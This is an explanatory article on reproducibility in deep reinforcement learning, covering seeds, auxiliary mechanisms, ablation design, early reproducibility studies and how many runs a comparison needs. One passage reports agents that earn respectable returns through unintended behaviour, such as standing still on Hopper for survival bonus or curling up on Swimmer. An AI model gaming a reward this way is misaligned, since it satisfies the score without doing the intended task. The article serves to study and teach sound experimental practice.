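# Ablation, random seeds and reproducibility in deep reinforcement learning: finding out what caused an agent's behaviour

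## Training runs, auxiliary mechanisms and what it means to say the reward caused a behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Researchers have trained such programs to play Go and Atari games and to control robots, and they now use the same methods to make language models better at mathematics and code.

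Two training runs with the same reward and settings can produce agents that behave differently, because each run uses random numbers. The reward is also only one of many parts of the training procedure. It therefore takes an experiment to test the causal claim that a trained agent has some habit because it was rewarded for it, even when that is the obvious explanation.

### A simulated walker

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* is a standard practice task from Gymnasium, a free software library. In a physics simulation, a flat, two-legged figure made of seven body parts has to move to the right without falling over.

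The agent is the program that controls the figure, and the environment is the simulation it acts in. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, the agent receives an observation made up of 17 numbers, which give the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the six joints and how fast everything is moving. It then outputs an action, which consists of six torques between −1 and 1, one for each hip, knee and ankle. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network, and learning means changing its weights.

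After each step, the environment returns a reward that is the sum of three terms. The walker gets 1 point for being "healthy", meaning that its torso is between 0.8 and 2.0 metres off the ground and tilts by no more than one radian (about 57 degrees). It also gets its forward speed in metres per second, and loses 0.001 times the sum of its squared torques as a small penalty for effort. An episode, or attempt, ends when the walker stops being healthy or after 1,000 steps, which is eight simulated seconds. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. It is about 1,000 for a walker that stands still for the whole episode and about 2,000 for one that walks at a metre per second. Using every joint at full force throughout would reduce the return by 6.

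### The training loop and the mechanisms in it

Training repeats a short cycle. The current policy acts for some thousands of steps while the algorithm records the observations, actions and rewards. A second network, the value network, predicts the return to expect from each situation. The algorithm compares the prediction with what happened, makes the actions that did better than expected more probable, and uses the adjusted policy to collect the next batch. Two million steps are about four and a half hours of simulated walking. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent generates its own training data, so the quality of the data depends on what the agent has already learned. A small early difference can therefore grow as training continues.

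Auxiliary mechanisms are the many components of this cycle that can shape behaviour without being part of the task reward. Several of those below come from a list in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), compiled from the standard code for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm.

Some auxiliary mechanisms act before the first reward arrives. The walker's network starts from random weights, and the initialisation scheme sets how large they are in each layer; small weights in the last layer keep the first torques small. A language model starts with habits from long pretraining on text and usually from further training on example answers, so the reward may strengthen a habit that it did not create.

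Other mechanisms act while the agent collects experience. Observation normalisation rescales each of the 17 inputs to mean zero and variance one, and the code then clips extreme values, so the network never receives the raw state. The policy outputs a distribution over torques and samples from it, so that the agent tries different actions and can learn which ones work. An entropy bonus is a term in the training objective that grows with the policy's randomness and keeps the policy from settling too early. An exploration bonus adds reward when the agent reaches situations it has seldom met. Either bonus may cause a walker to twitch or wander.

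Termination and time limits determine which experiences an agent can learn from. A fall ends the episode, so a fallen walker never practises getting up. If the algorithm treats the 1,000-step limit as though it were a fall, it will learn to expect no further reward at that point, even though the walker can't tell when the limit is near because none of the 17 numbers it observes records the time. Short limits also help agents that get stuck, which Patterson and colleagues compare to picking up a robot from a corner and putting it back where it can learn.

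The algorithm then processes the rewards. PPO's standard code divides them by a running measure of their spread and clips the result to a range such as −10 to 10, so every scaled reward above 10 becomes 10. Other researchers multiply every reward by a constant, often 0.1, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) describes. Multiplying preserves the ratio between the walker's three terms but changes the size of the learning signal.

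Discounting comes next. Most algorithms maximise a weighted sum

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

in which the discount factor γ lies just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. For the walker 100 steps are 0.8 seconds, so this agent in effect plans about a second ahead, and a reckless lunge may pay where a steady gait would have earned more over the full eight. When the task itself has no discount, Patterson and colleagues count γ as a setting inside the agent and recommend measuring performance by the undiscounted return.

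Last comes the update. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the advantage, the amount by which the action did better than expected. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ).

Update clipping is meant to keep each new policy close to the last. If ε is 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a good action becomes 1.2 times as probable as before. The same code also limits the size of the gradient and, on some tasks, lowers the learning rate during training.

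Engstrom and colleagues call a change of this kind a code-level optimisation when it appears only in the code, or when the paper mentions it as a side detail.

### Runs, seeds and arms

A run is one complete training of one agent, from initial weights to final weights. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before the run, such as the learning rate, the size of the network or γ. The codebase is the program that implements the algorithm, and two codebases for the same algorithm may contain different mechanisms. The random seed is a number that fixes the run's pseudo-random choices, including the initial weights, the sampled actions and the small random shifts in the walker's starting pose.

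Patterson and colleagues compare an algorithm with all its hyperparameters set to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and the agent produced by each run to a single rat. The agents differ by nature, because they start with different weights, and by nurture, because each has its own stream of experience. Observing one agent is therefore not enough to describe the algorithm, just as observing one rat is not enough to describe its subspecies.

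That variation between runs is easy to confuse with evaluation noise, which is the spread of scores from repeated tests of the same trained weights. A trained walker scores a little differently in each test episode because its starting pose varies. Testing it a thousand times gives a precise estimate of its average score, but doesn't show how a walker trained with another seed would score, so most comparisons treat the run as the unit of analysis.

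An ablation is an experiment that removes or disables one component and measures what changes. Each condition is an arm, usually trained with several seeds. A confound is a difference between the arms, other than the one under study, that could explain the result. If two arms come from different codebases, any difference between the codebases is a possible confound.

### Attribution as a counterfactual

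Suppose that the trained walker moves with gentle torques and that the reward penalizes torque. The penalty may still have nothing to do with the gentleness, because it can never exceed 0.006 points a step, whereas staying upright adds 1 point. The walker might be gentle because its initial weights were small and training never moved them far, or because violent movements lead to falls.

To attribute a behaviour to a factor is to claim that changing the factor, with the rest fixed, would change the behaviour. Statisticians have a notation for such claims, the potential outcomes framework, which Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace to Jerzy Neyman's work on randomised experiments in 1923. Each unit has one outcome under treatment and another under control, and an observer gets to see only one of them. For reinforcement learning, let Y(r, m, s) be some measured behaviour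 of the agent that results from reward r, mechanisms m and seed s. The effect of using reward r and not r′ is then

mean over s of [ Y(r, m, s) − Y(r′, m, s) ].

For the walker, r is the standard reward, r′ is that reward without the torque penalty, and Y is the average sum of squared torques per step. The numbers below are invented.

| Seed | With the charge | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
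| 1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 |

A single run gives an experimenter one cell of this table, say the 1.9, and nothing to compare it with. One run per arm gives a row, but the first row suggests that the charge makes the walker much gentler and the second suggests the opposite. Over all four seeds, the average difference is small compared with the spread, so the data do not show that the charge has any effect.

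*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, a 2024 textbook, notes that identical twins would reveal individual treatment effects if only the treatment could make their outcomes differ. Medicine lacks such twins, but two simulation runs with the same seed come close. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), an experiment on language model pretraining, calls its comparison run a "seed-matched twin". *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to trained agents. In a deterministic environment with fixed seeds, an untouched copy shows what the disturbed agent would have done without the disturbance.

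Two training runs that share a seed but use different rewards drift apart. After the first update under a different reward, the weights differ, so the next experiences differ, and the same random numbers then apply to different situations. Almost any other small change could also have made the runs diverge. The difference between the two runs is a true effect of the reward for that seed, but it may be very little evidence of what the reward does in general, which is why researchers average over seeds.

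The average effect is the right quantity for claims about what a reward tends to produce, but not for questions about one finished model. Wang and colleagues give the example of someone who would win $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, says heads and loses. Choosing heads over tails has an average effect of zero, but on that flip tails would have won the money. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) ask how a finished model would behave if the updates from one stage of its training, such as pretraining, had not occurred.

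Under this definition, whether the reward caused a behaviour also depends on the alternative reward r′, so a causal claim is incomplete without it. Comparing against a walker trained on no reward is very different from comparing against one whose reward lacks a single term. A control reward is a zero, constant, random or altered reward that an experimenter substitutes to see which behaviour survives. The substitution may change more than the reward's content. For example, dropping the 1 point for health also makes the total reward smaller, and without reward scaling that alone can alter how fast the network learns.

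The answer depends on m. For example, if a fall ends the episode, a fallen walker loses all its future forward reward. The forward reward therefore already favours staying up, and removing the health bonus might change little. If falls don't end the episode, the bonus may be the only thing that favours walking over crawling. Detecting this interaction requires a factorial design, which trains agents under every combination of the factors.

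The reward hardly constrains some behaviours. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reward that scores only whether a language model's final answer is correct, which leaves open whether the model admits to a failed attempt. Such behaviour then depends on other parts of the training or on chance.

### Three questions that share the word "reproducible"

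*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) calls reproducibility "a confused terminology", and researchers have proposed several sets of terms to clarify it. To attribute a behaviour to a cause, we need to answer three questions separately.

*Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) uses the term technical replicability for the ability to repeat a run exactly. This requires the code, the settings and the seed, and even these may not suffice. PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU, even with identical seeds, according to its documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026). Feng and colleagues treat low-level differences in floating-point arithmetic as a source of variation separate from the seed.

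Repeating a run exactly cannot show whether a result holds across seeds, because it returns the same lucky or unlucky run each time. In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) make the general point that a finding can fail to reproduce even when the methods behind it are reproducible.

A result can be repeatable and hold up across new seeds but still be attributed to the wrong cause. In versions 2 to 4 of the walking task, the figure's right foot had less friction than its left, 0.9 against 1.9. Version 5 gave both feet 1.9, and according to the Farama Foundation the right foot now slides less and takes more force to move. If an experimenter trained walkers with the torque penalty on version 4 and walkers without it on version 5, the first group might well use gentler torques because of the lower friction rather than the penalty. Anyone with the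 same code could repeat every run, and a hundred new seeds could confirm the difference, but neither check would reveal that friction had caused it.

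## The first reproducibility studies, 2017 to 2018

Before 2018, researchers who proposed a new deep reinforcement learning algorithm usually trained it a few times on each task and compared its average score with that of an older algorithm. Few tested whether the difference could have come from the random seeds, and many gave too little detail for readers to tell whether the older algorithm had run with sensible settings. In 2017 two groups examined these practices, one on simulated robots and the other on Atari games.

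### Few runs, and sometimes only the best

Henderson and colleagues checked how many runs seven papers on widely used algorithms had averaged. Three papers used five runs, one used three, and one used between three and nine. The other two averaged only their best runs, the top five in one paper and the top two or three in the other. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that the original results for the deep Q-network (DQN), the program that reached human-level scores on many Atari games in 2015, came from a single run.

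Researchers did few runs largely because runs took so much computing time. Five runs on each of about 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days of GPU time, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021).

Averaging only the best runs makes an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose two teams each train the same algorithm five times, and its scores follow a bell curve. One team averages all five runs and the other averages its best two. The second team's figure will be 0.83 standard deviations higher on average. If the second team trains 20 agents and keeps the best two, the expected gap is about 1.6 standard deviations, so a reader needs to know how many runs a team left out. Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, noted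 that several public codebases included a routine for finding the best random seed.

Reporting the highest point of a learning curve has a similar effect. For one algorithm on one task, Islam and colleagues list an average return of 858 and a maximum average return of 1,642 from the same runs. Many papers at the time published only the maximum.

### Changing one setting at a time

Islam and colleagues studied two algorithms that researchers often used as baselines for new methods to beat. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, explicitly limits how far each update may move the policy. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains one network to estimate the return from an action and a second, the policy, to choose actions with high estimates. The tasks were Hopper, a one-legged figure that falls over easily, and HalfCheetah, a running figure with more stable dynamics.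 Both tasks run in MuJoCo, the physics simulator also used for the walker.

Islam and colleagues changed one hyperparameter at a time, left the others at their defaults and averaged five runs for each value. On HalfCheetah, both algorithms did best with a policy network whose two hidden layers had 400 and 300 units. Two earlier papers had used a different network when they ran these algorithms as baselines. With the best settings found, TRPO reached an average return of 3,576 on HalfCheetah after 500 iterations, whereas the creators of the same codebase had reported 1,914. A new method that scored 2,500 would therefore appear to outperform TRPO if it were compared only with the published result.

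Three of the four authors then worked on the larger study by Henderson and colleagues. It added PPO and ACKTR, an algorithm that uses an estimate of the objective's curvature to adjust its updates. Agents trained for two million steps, and every condition used the same five seeds. The table shows some final returns for three policy network sizes. The number after ± is the standard error, an estimate of how far a five-run average typically lies from the true average.

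| Algorithm and task | 64-64 | 100-50-25 | 400-300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 2790 ± 62 | 2592 ± 196 | 61 ± 33 |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 2201 ± 323 | 1314 ± 340 | −1180 ± 444 |
| TRPO, Hopper | 2828 ± 70 | 2812 ± 88 | 2909 ± 87 |
| DDPG, HalfCheetah | 4198 ± 606 | 5600 ± 601 | 5579 ± 354 |

PPO did well on Hopper with the smallest network and learned almost nothing with the largest. The same change made little difference to TRPO and, if anything, helped DDPG. This undermines the common idea that a comparison is fair if every algorithm has identical settings. TRPO and PPO scored about the same on Hopper with 64-64 networks, but TRPO scored almost 50 times as much as PPO with 400-300 networks.

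The large network may have hurt PPO by making its updates too big. Henderson and colleagues measured how far each update moved the policy, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The average was 33.5 times as high with the 400-300 network as with the 64-64 one. They suggest that a large network may need a different clipping range or learning rate. The problem was clearly in the policy network, because PPO still scored 2,704 on Hopper when only its value network had 400 and 300 units. But the team changed one setting at a time, so their experiment can't show whether a lower learning rate would have restored PPO's performance with the large policy network. They would have needed a factorial design to test that.

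### One algorithm in several codebases

Henderson and colleagues also ran TRPO and DDPG in three codebases each, with 64-64 policy networks throughout.

| Algorithm and codebase | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 1939 ± 140 | 2674 ± 227 |
| TRPO, rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1303 ± 89 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2828 ± 70 |
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 4198 ± 606 | 1632 ± 459 |
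| DDPG, rllabplusplus | 2771 ± 535 | 593 ± 155 |
| DDPG, rllab | 1573 ± 385 | 749 ± 271 |

The ranking of TRPO codebases depended on the task. OpenAI Baselines scored lowest on HalfCheetah but highest on Hopper. A researcher who wanted a baseline that was easy to beat could have chosen a low-scoring codebase for either task, and a reader who saw only the name "TRPO" would not have known which one was used.

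The TRPO figures need some care because the codebases were not the only difference. According to the supplement, the team's version of rllab offered only a linear value function, while the others used a neural network. In a comparison of learning curves at default settings, the team also used batches of 20,000 steps for rllab and the original code, but 5,000 for OpenAI Baselines. The DDPG comparison is cleaner because the supplement describes the same default settings for all three codebases. The best HalfCheetah average was still 2.7 times the worst, which is good evidence that details of the code matter, although it doesn't identify which details.

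The two studies reached opposite conclusions about batch size. Islam and colleagues found that TRPO did best with the largest batch they tried, 25,000 steps. Henderson and colleagues found that 1,024 worked best and that performance fell as batches grew. The results probably differed because the teams used different rules for when to stop training. Islam and colleagues ran every variant for the same number of iterations, so agents with the largest batches got 25 times as much experience as those with the smallest. Henderson and colleagues generally stopped at two million steps, which allows 80 updates with batches of 25,000 and almost 2,000 with batches of 1,024.

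### The same reward on a different scale

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy has the highest return. Henderson and colleagues tested whether it changes the trained agent. They trained DDPG with seven multipliers between 0.0001 and 100, each with and without layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a network layer to a standard mean and spread.

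On HalfCheetah, agents failed to learn with reward multipliers below 0.01. Layer normalisation changed the multiplier's effect, so the two auxiliary mechanisms interacted. The results also differed between tasks. Henderson and colleagues took the role of layer normalisation as a sign that the problem comes from training deep networks by gradient descent. One possible cause, judging from their settings, is that the value network's training objective included a penalty on large weights, which didn't shrink along with the rewards. With tiny rewards, this penalty could outweigh the errors that the network needed to learn from.

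Earlier papers had recommended multiplying rewards by 0.1 for DDPG. Islam and colleagues found that unscaled rewards gave much higher returns on HalfCheetah, and Henderson and colleagues found that multipliers of 1 or 10 often worked well. They advised tuning the multiplier whenever DDPG serves as a baseline.

Reward size is therefore a serious confound in any experiment that removes a reward term. If a DDPG agent stopped running on HalfCheetah after losing a large term, the remaining rewards might have been too small for it to learn from.

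### What the return leaves out

At default settings, the ranking of the four algorithms depended on the task. DDPG came first on HalfCheetah, with a mean return of 5,037 compared with 1,254 for TRPO. It came last on Hopper, where it scored 1,632 and TRPO scored 2,965. TRPO's HalfCheetah result is hard to explain, because the table of network sizes gives 205 for what appear to be the same code, task and default settings.

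An agent could also earn a respectable return through the wrong behaviour. On Hopper, DDPG learned to stay upright until the time limit, which earns about 1,000 points in survival bonus without much hopping. On Swimmer, where a jointed figure must propel itself through a fluid, an agent could collect about 130 points by curling up and flailing, compared with averages of 107 for PPO and 214 for TRPO. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommended showing the trained policy in action alongside its score.

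### Ten runs in two groups of five

To isolate the effect of the seed, the researchers trained ten TRPO agents on HalfCheetah with identical settings and different seeds. They split the agents into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two averages were far apart, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The t-value is the difference between two averages divided by its estimated standard error, and p is the probability of a value at least that extreme if both groups come from the same distribution. These groups did come from the same distribution, so the test indicated a difference that did not exist. Islam and colleagues published this result first, and Henderson and colleagues later reported it with the same statistics.

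How surprising the gap between the two groups is depends on how the researchers chose them. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and someone who searched them all could expect to find a wide gap. The supplement to the Henderson paper describes a random division, as do Islam and colleagues, but neither team says how many divisions it tried. Islam and colleagues wanted to know whether random groupings could produce significant differences. One example shows that they can, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

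The p-value is not reliable either. Both teams describe the test as an average over all of training, and the printed numbers don't fit a single test, since t = −9.09 with five runs per group would give a p of about 0.00002. Presumably the researchers ran a test at many points in training and averaged the t-values and p-values separately, but an average p-value doesn't have the usual meaning.

Ten runs also can't support a p-value this low without assumptions about how the scores are distributed. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so even the most extreme division had a 1 in 126 chance of being drawn, or 0.008. If scores follow a bell curve, comparing the five best runs with the five worst typically gives a t of only about 4. To get a t of 9, the runs would have to form two tight clusters, and the random division would have to separate them.

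On Hopper, the same procedure gave t = 2.22 and p = 0.18, which is not significant. Islam and colleagues put that result in a footnote, and Henderson and colleagues featured only HalfCheetah in their main text.

The conclusion that five runs can mislead is still sound, because the ordinary standard errors support it and do not depend on how the runs are grouped. PPO's average on HalfCheetah was 2,201, with a standard error of 323. If that estimate is right, two new five-run averages of the same PPO would differ by about 365 points on average. Seeds alone would produce a gap of at least 15% almost half the time, so a claimed 15% improvement over PPO based on five runs of each algorithm could easily be due to chance. Henderson and colleagues suggested using power analysis to choose the number of runs, but did not recommend a specific number.

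### Atari and the agent that memorised

Machado and colleagues reviewed research on the Arcade Learning Environment, a software platform with about 60 Atari games, and found that researchers were comparing scores obtained under different experimental setups. Some ended a training episode when the player lost a life, and others only when the game was over. Some tuned hyperparameters on a few games and tested on the rest, while others tuned on every game or separately for each one. Some measured training in episodes, which gives more experience to agents that survive longer, and others counted frames of play.

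Their final scores also measured different things. DQN's creators tested the policy regularly during training and reported the best version's score. This can hide a later drop in performance. Machado and colleagues showed that on the game Centipede, a simpler algorithm reached a high score early in training and then could no longer match it. The best of many noisy scores also overstates how good that version is, unless researchers test it again and report the new score.

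Another weakness was that almost all the games were deterministic. A game always began in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same result, so an agent could do well by memorising button presses. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute, which stores the sequences it has tried in a tree and replays the best one found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for something better.

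They then introduced sticky actions, where the game has a 25% chance at each time step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of using the new one. The table shows average scores after 50 million frames.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6909 | 308 | 3501 | 3123 |
| Beam Rider | 1132 | 428 | 4687 | 4552 |
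| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1397 | 1431 |
| Space Invaders | 1432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic version of Asterix, the Brute scored twice as much as DQN. With sticky actions, the Brute lost more than 95% of its score, while DQN lost about a tenth. The test is well designed because the researchers changed one feature of the environment for both algorithms, so the contrast shows that the Brute's scores depended on determinism and DQN's mostly didn't. Earlier remedies, such as starting each game after a random number of idle steps, left the rest of the game deterministic, so methods like the Brute still performed well.

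Machado and colleagues also published new DQN results on 60 games, with five runs each. DQN scored significantly higher after 200 million frames than after 100 million in only 18 games, but they warned that five runs might be too few to detect an improvement.

### Which recommendations took hold

Islam and colleagues asked researchers to publish all their hyperparameters, use reasonably good ones for the baselines, and report averages with standard deviations over more than five runs. Henderson and colleagues also recommended significance tests, publishing code, and checking that each baseline matches its original results. Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions and a single standard score, the average over the last episodes of training.

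The Atari proposals were the most widely adopted. When Agarwal and colleagues compared leading algorithms on 55 Atari games in 2021, they used results with sticky actions and described averaging the final training episodes as typical practice. Sticky actions were easy to adopt because Machado and colleagues had built them into the platform.

The number of runs barely changed. In a selection of landmark papers, Agarwal and colleagues found that five runs or fewer had been common since DQN. They chose the papers themselves, so this isn't a survey of the field, but run counts were similar in the 18 papers they cite for Atari 100k, a newer benchmark that allows only two to three hours of play per game. Six of those papers used three runs, nine used five, two used ten and one used twenty. Atari 100k takes far less computation than the full Atari benchmark, so computation can't be the whole explanation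 for the small number of runs.

Papers also continued to report maximum scores. The paper with twenty runs, which introduced an algorithm called CURL, reported the highest of ten evaluations during training. Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm, DER, in the same way and got results far above those published for CURL, so DER appeared to be the better of the two when both were measured consistently. The paper on another algorithm, SUNRISE, used the best of eight hyperparameter settings, chosen separately for each game.

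Agarwal and colleagues used published code for two of the five algorithms in their main case study, obtained the code for a third from its authors and had to reimplement the other two. The third algorithm's evaluation settings made the agent act at random 5% of the time, instead of the usual 0.1%.

In December 2018 Joelle Pineau, a co-author of the Henderson paper, gave the talk *Reproducible, Reusable, and Robust Reinforcement Learning* at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. By 2021 the conference's checklist for authors asked whether they had reported error bars. Agarwal and colleagues still judged that earlier calls for rigour had not made the field's results reliable. They doubted that most projects had the resources for enough runs, and proposed statistics that draw more information from a few.

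## Where run-to-run differences come from and how many seeds a comparison needs

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on how much runs of the same algorithm differ. One seed usually controls several random processes, so training with different seeds shows the total spread but not what produced it. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) separated these processes by writing a deterministic version of DQN and then adding back one source of randomness at a time.

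### Letting randomness back in

Their agents learned Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks. DQN's network estimates the expected return from each action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training normally has several sources of randomness besides the initial weights. The agent explores by choosing actions at random, always at first and 10% of the time after the first million frames. It learns from minibatches, small random samples of its stored experience. The graphics processor (GPU) can also return slightly different results for the same calculation.

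Nagarajan and colleagues gave each random process its own seed and switched on PyTorch's deterministic mode for the GPU. They trained six groups of five agents for 20 million steps, varying one source of randomness in each group except one, where nothing varied. They tested each agent on 100 games without exploratory actions, using the same 100 starting positions, so differences in score came only from the networks. Agents in the group with sticky actions instead shared 100 fixed seeds for the repeated actions.

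| What varied between the five runs | Average final score | Standard deviation | As % of average | Same %, using each run's best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% | 6% |
| Minibatch sampling | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% | 21% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% | 11% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% | 24% |
| Sticky actions | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% | 26% |

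Any one of these sources was enough to make the runs differ noticeably. Their ranking by spread is much less certain, because five runs give only a rough estimate of it. Minibatch sampling had the smallest spread in final scores but one of the largest in best scores, because one agent once averaged over 200. The researchers found no significant difference in spread between the group with different initial weights and the group with different exploration. The sticky-action group isn't comparable with the rest, because its agents faced a harder game and explored less.

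The GPU result is the most surprising, because it comes from rounding errors, which have nothing to do with the algorithm. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A GPU splits long sums between many processors, and the order in which it combines the parts can change from run to run. Two networks trained with the same seed can therefore have weights that differ in the last digits.

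This makes no visible difference for tens of thousands of steps. Then two actions have almost equal estimates, one agent moves left where the other moves right, and the ball takes a different path. The agents now store different experiences and learn different things from them, so their actions differ more. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect, and the spread between runs grew as training went on.

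The percentages in the table are not shares of a total, because any small difference can set off the cascade. Removing one source of randomness may therefore barely reduce the spread if the others remain. Initial weights may be a partial exception, because they also give each agent a different starting point.

Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) found the same contrast with PPO in *GzDRL*. They trained a simulated drone to hover, using software that keeps the agent and the robot simulator Gazebo in step. Five runs with the same seed produced identical weights at every checkpoint. Five runs with different seeds had an average return of 18.08 and a standard deviation of 1.27 (7% of the average). Hovering is a simple task and the runs lasted only 500,000 steps, so this figure is a poor guide to the spread on harder tasks.

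When Nagarajan and colleagues ran their deterministic code on two computers with different GPUs and software, they got different learning curves. The repeatable run also wasn't typical, since the deterministic Breakout agents scored 146.7, higher than the average of every other group.

### One trained agent can have a wide range of scores

Some of the apparent variation between runs may be evaluation noise. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained ten agents with different seeds for each combination of three algorithms and five Atari games, then had each agent play its game 100 times. The games did not use sticky actions.

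On Breakout, the PPO agents' scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. The average was 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, which would wrongly suggest consistent play. On Q\*bert, agents trained with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, had scores with two separate peaks. Their average of 2,425 fell between the peaks, so it was among their least likely scores. On Space Invaders, by contrast, two peaks appeared only when the researchers pooled the agents, because the seeds had produced better and worse agents.

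In one set of ten agents, all the score distributions looked alike. An experimenter who tested each agent on only two or three games would have seen large gaps between them and blamed the seed. The remedy is to play more test games. Playing 100 takes far less computing than training another agent, but the extra games don't count as extra runs.

### False positives, false negatives and two tests

Researchers also need to decide whether the gap between two averages is more than luck. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain the standard statistics for this in *How Many Random Seeds?*. A false positive is a claim that two algorithms differ when they don't, and a false negative is a failure to detect a real difference. The significance level α is the rate of false positives that the researcher will accept, usually 5%. Statistical power is 1 − β, where β is the rate of false negatives, and the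 usual target is 80%. With a fixed number of runs, lowering one error rate raises the other.

Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which uses

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where x̄ is an arm's average score, s its standard deviation and n its number of runs. The ordinary t-test assumes that both algorithms vary equally, and Welch's version doesn't. The difference is significant if t is beyond a threshold, which is about 2.31 for five runs per arm with equal spreads and falls towards 1.96 as runs are added. The higher threshold for small samples makes up for the uncertainty in s.

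The bootstrap test requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The researcher draws n scores at random from the n observed in each arm, allowing repeats, and records the difference between the two averages. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form a confidence interval, and the result is significant if the interval excludes zero. But five scores seldom include the extremes an algorithm can produce, and resampling can't add them. With five runs per arm, the interval is roughly a quarter narrower than the one from a t-test.

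To show how a comparison can mislead, the researchers ran the same DDPG code on HalfCheetah as if it were two algorithms, with five seeds each. Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points, so both methods wrongly found a significant difference.

This resembles the earlier split of ten TRPO runs, but Colas and colleagues also measured how often such chance differences occur. They took 42 runs of DDPG, repeatedly drew two random groups from them and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test gave a false positive about 10% of the time. The rate for Welch's test was only slightly above the intended 5%.

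Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer again favoured Welch's test in a larger comparison of six tests, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019). They used artificial score distributions and 192 real runs each of SAC and TD3, two successors to DDPG. They advised against the bootstrap test with fewer than 50 runs per arm, up from 20 in their 2018 paper. Rank-based tests, which many textbooks recommend for data that don't follow a bell curve, did badly when one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric, and more runs made them worse. Welch's test also produced up to 10% false positives with skewed scores, so Colas and his colleagues suggested setting α to 0.01 when in doubt.

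Their warning against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs is less convincing. A permutation test shuffles the scores between the arms and counts how many shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one. There are only three ways to divide four scores into two pairs, so with two runs per arm a correct test can never be significant at 5%. Yet in the published tables, the test detects differences with two runs per arm, often more than 40% of the time. Their code probably handled tiny samples incorrectly.

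### Calculating the number of runs

If each arm has n runs and both have standard deviation σ, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. For the experiment to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference Δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting Δ equal to (1.96 + 0.84) σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

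n = 2(z₀.₉₇₅ + z₀.₈)² σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ²

where z₀.₉₇₅ = 1.96 and z₀.₈ = 0.84 are points on the standard bell curve. Only the ratio of σ to Δ matters, and halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs.

The five PPO agents that Henderson and colleagues trained on HalfCheetah averaged 2,201 points with a standard error of 323, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 323 × √5, or about 722. To detect a difference of 700 points, the formula gives 15.7 × (722/700)² = 16.7, which rounds up to 17 runs per arm. An exact calculation with the t-distribution gives 18. Detecting a 15% improvement on the agents' average, or 330 points, would take about 75 runs per arm.

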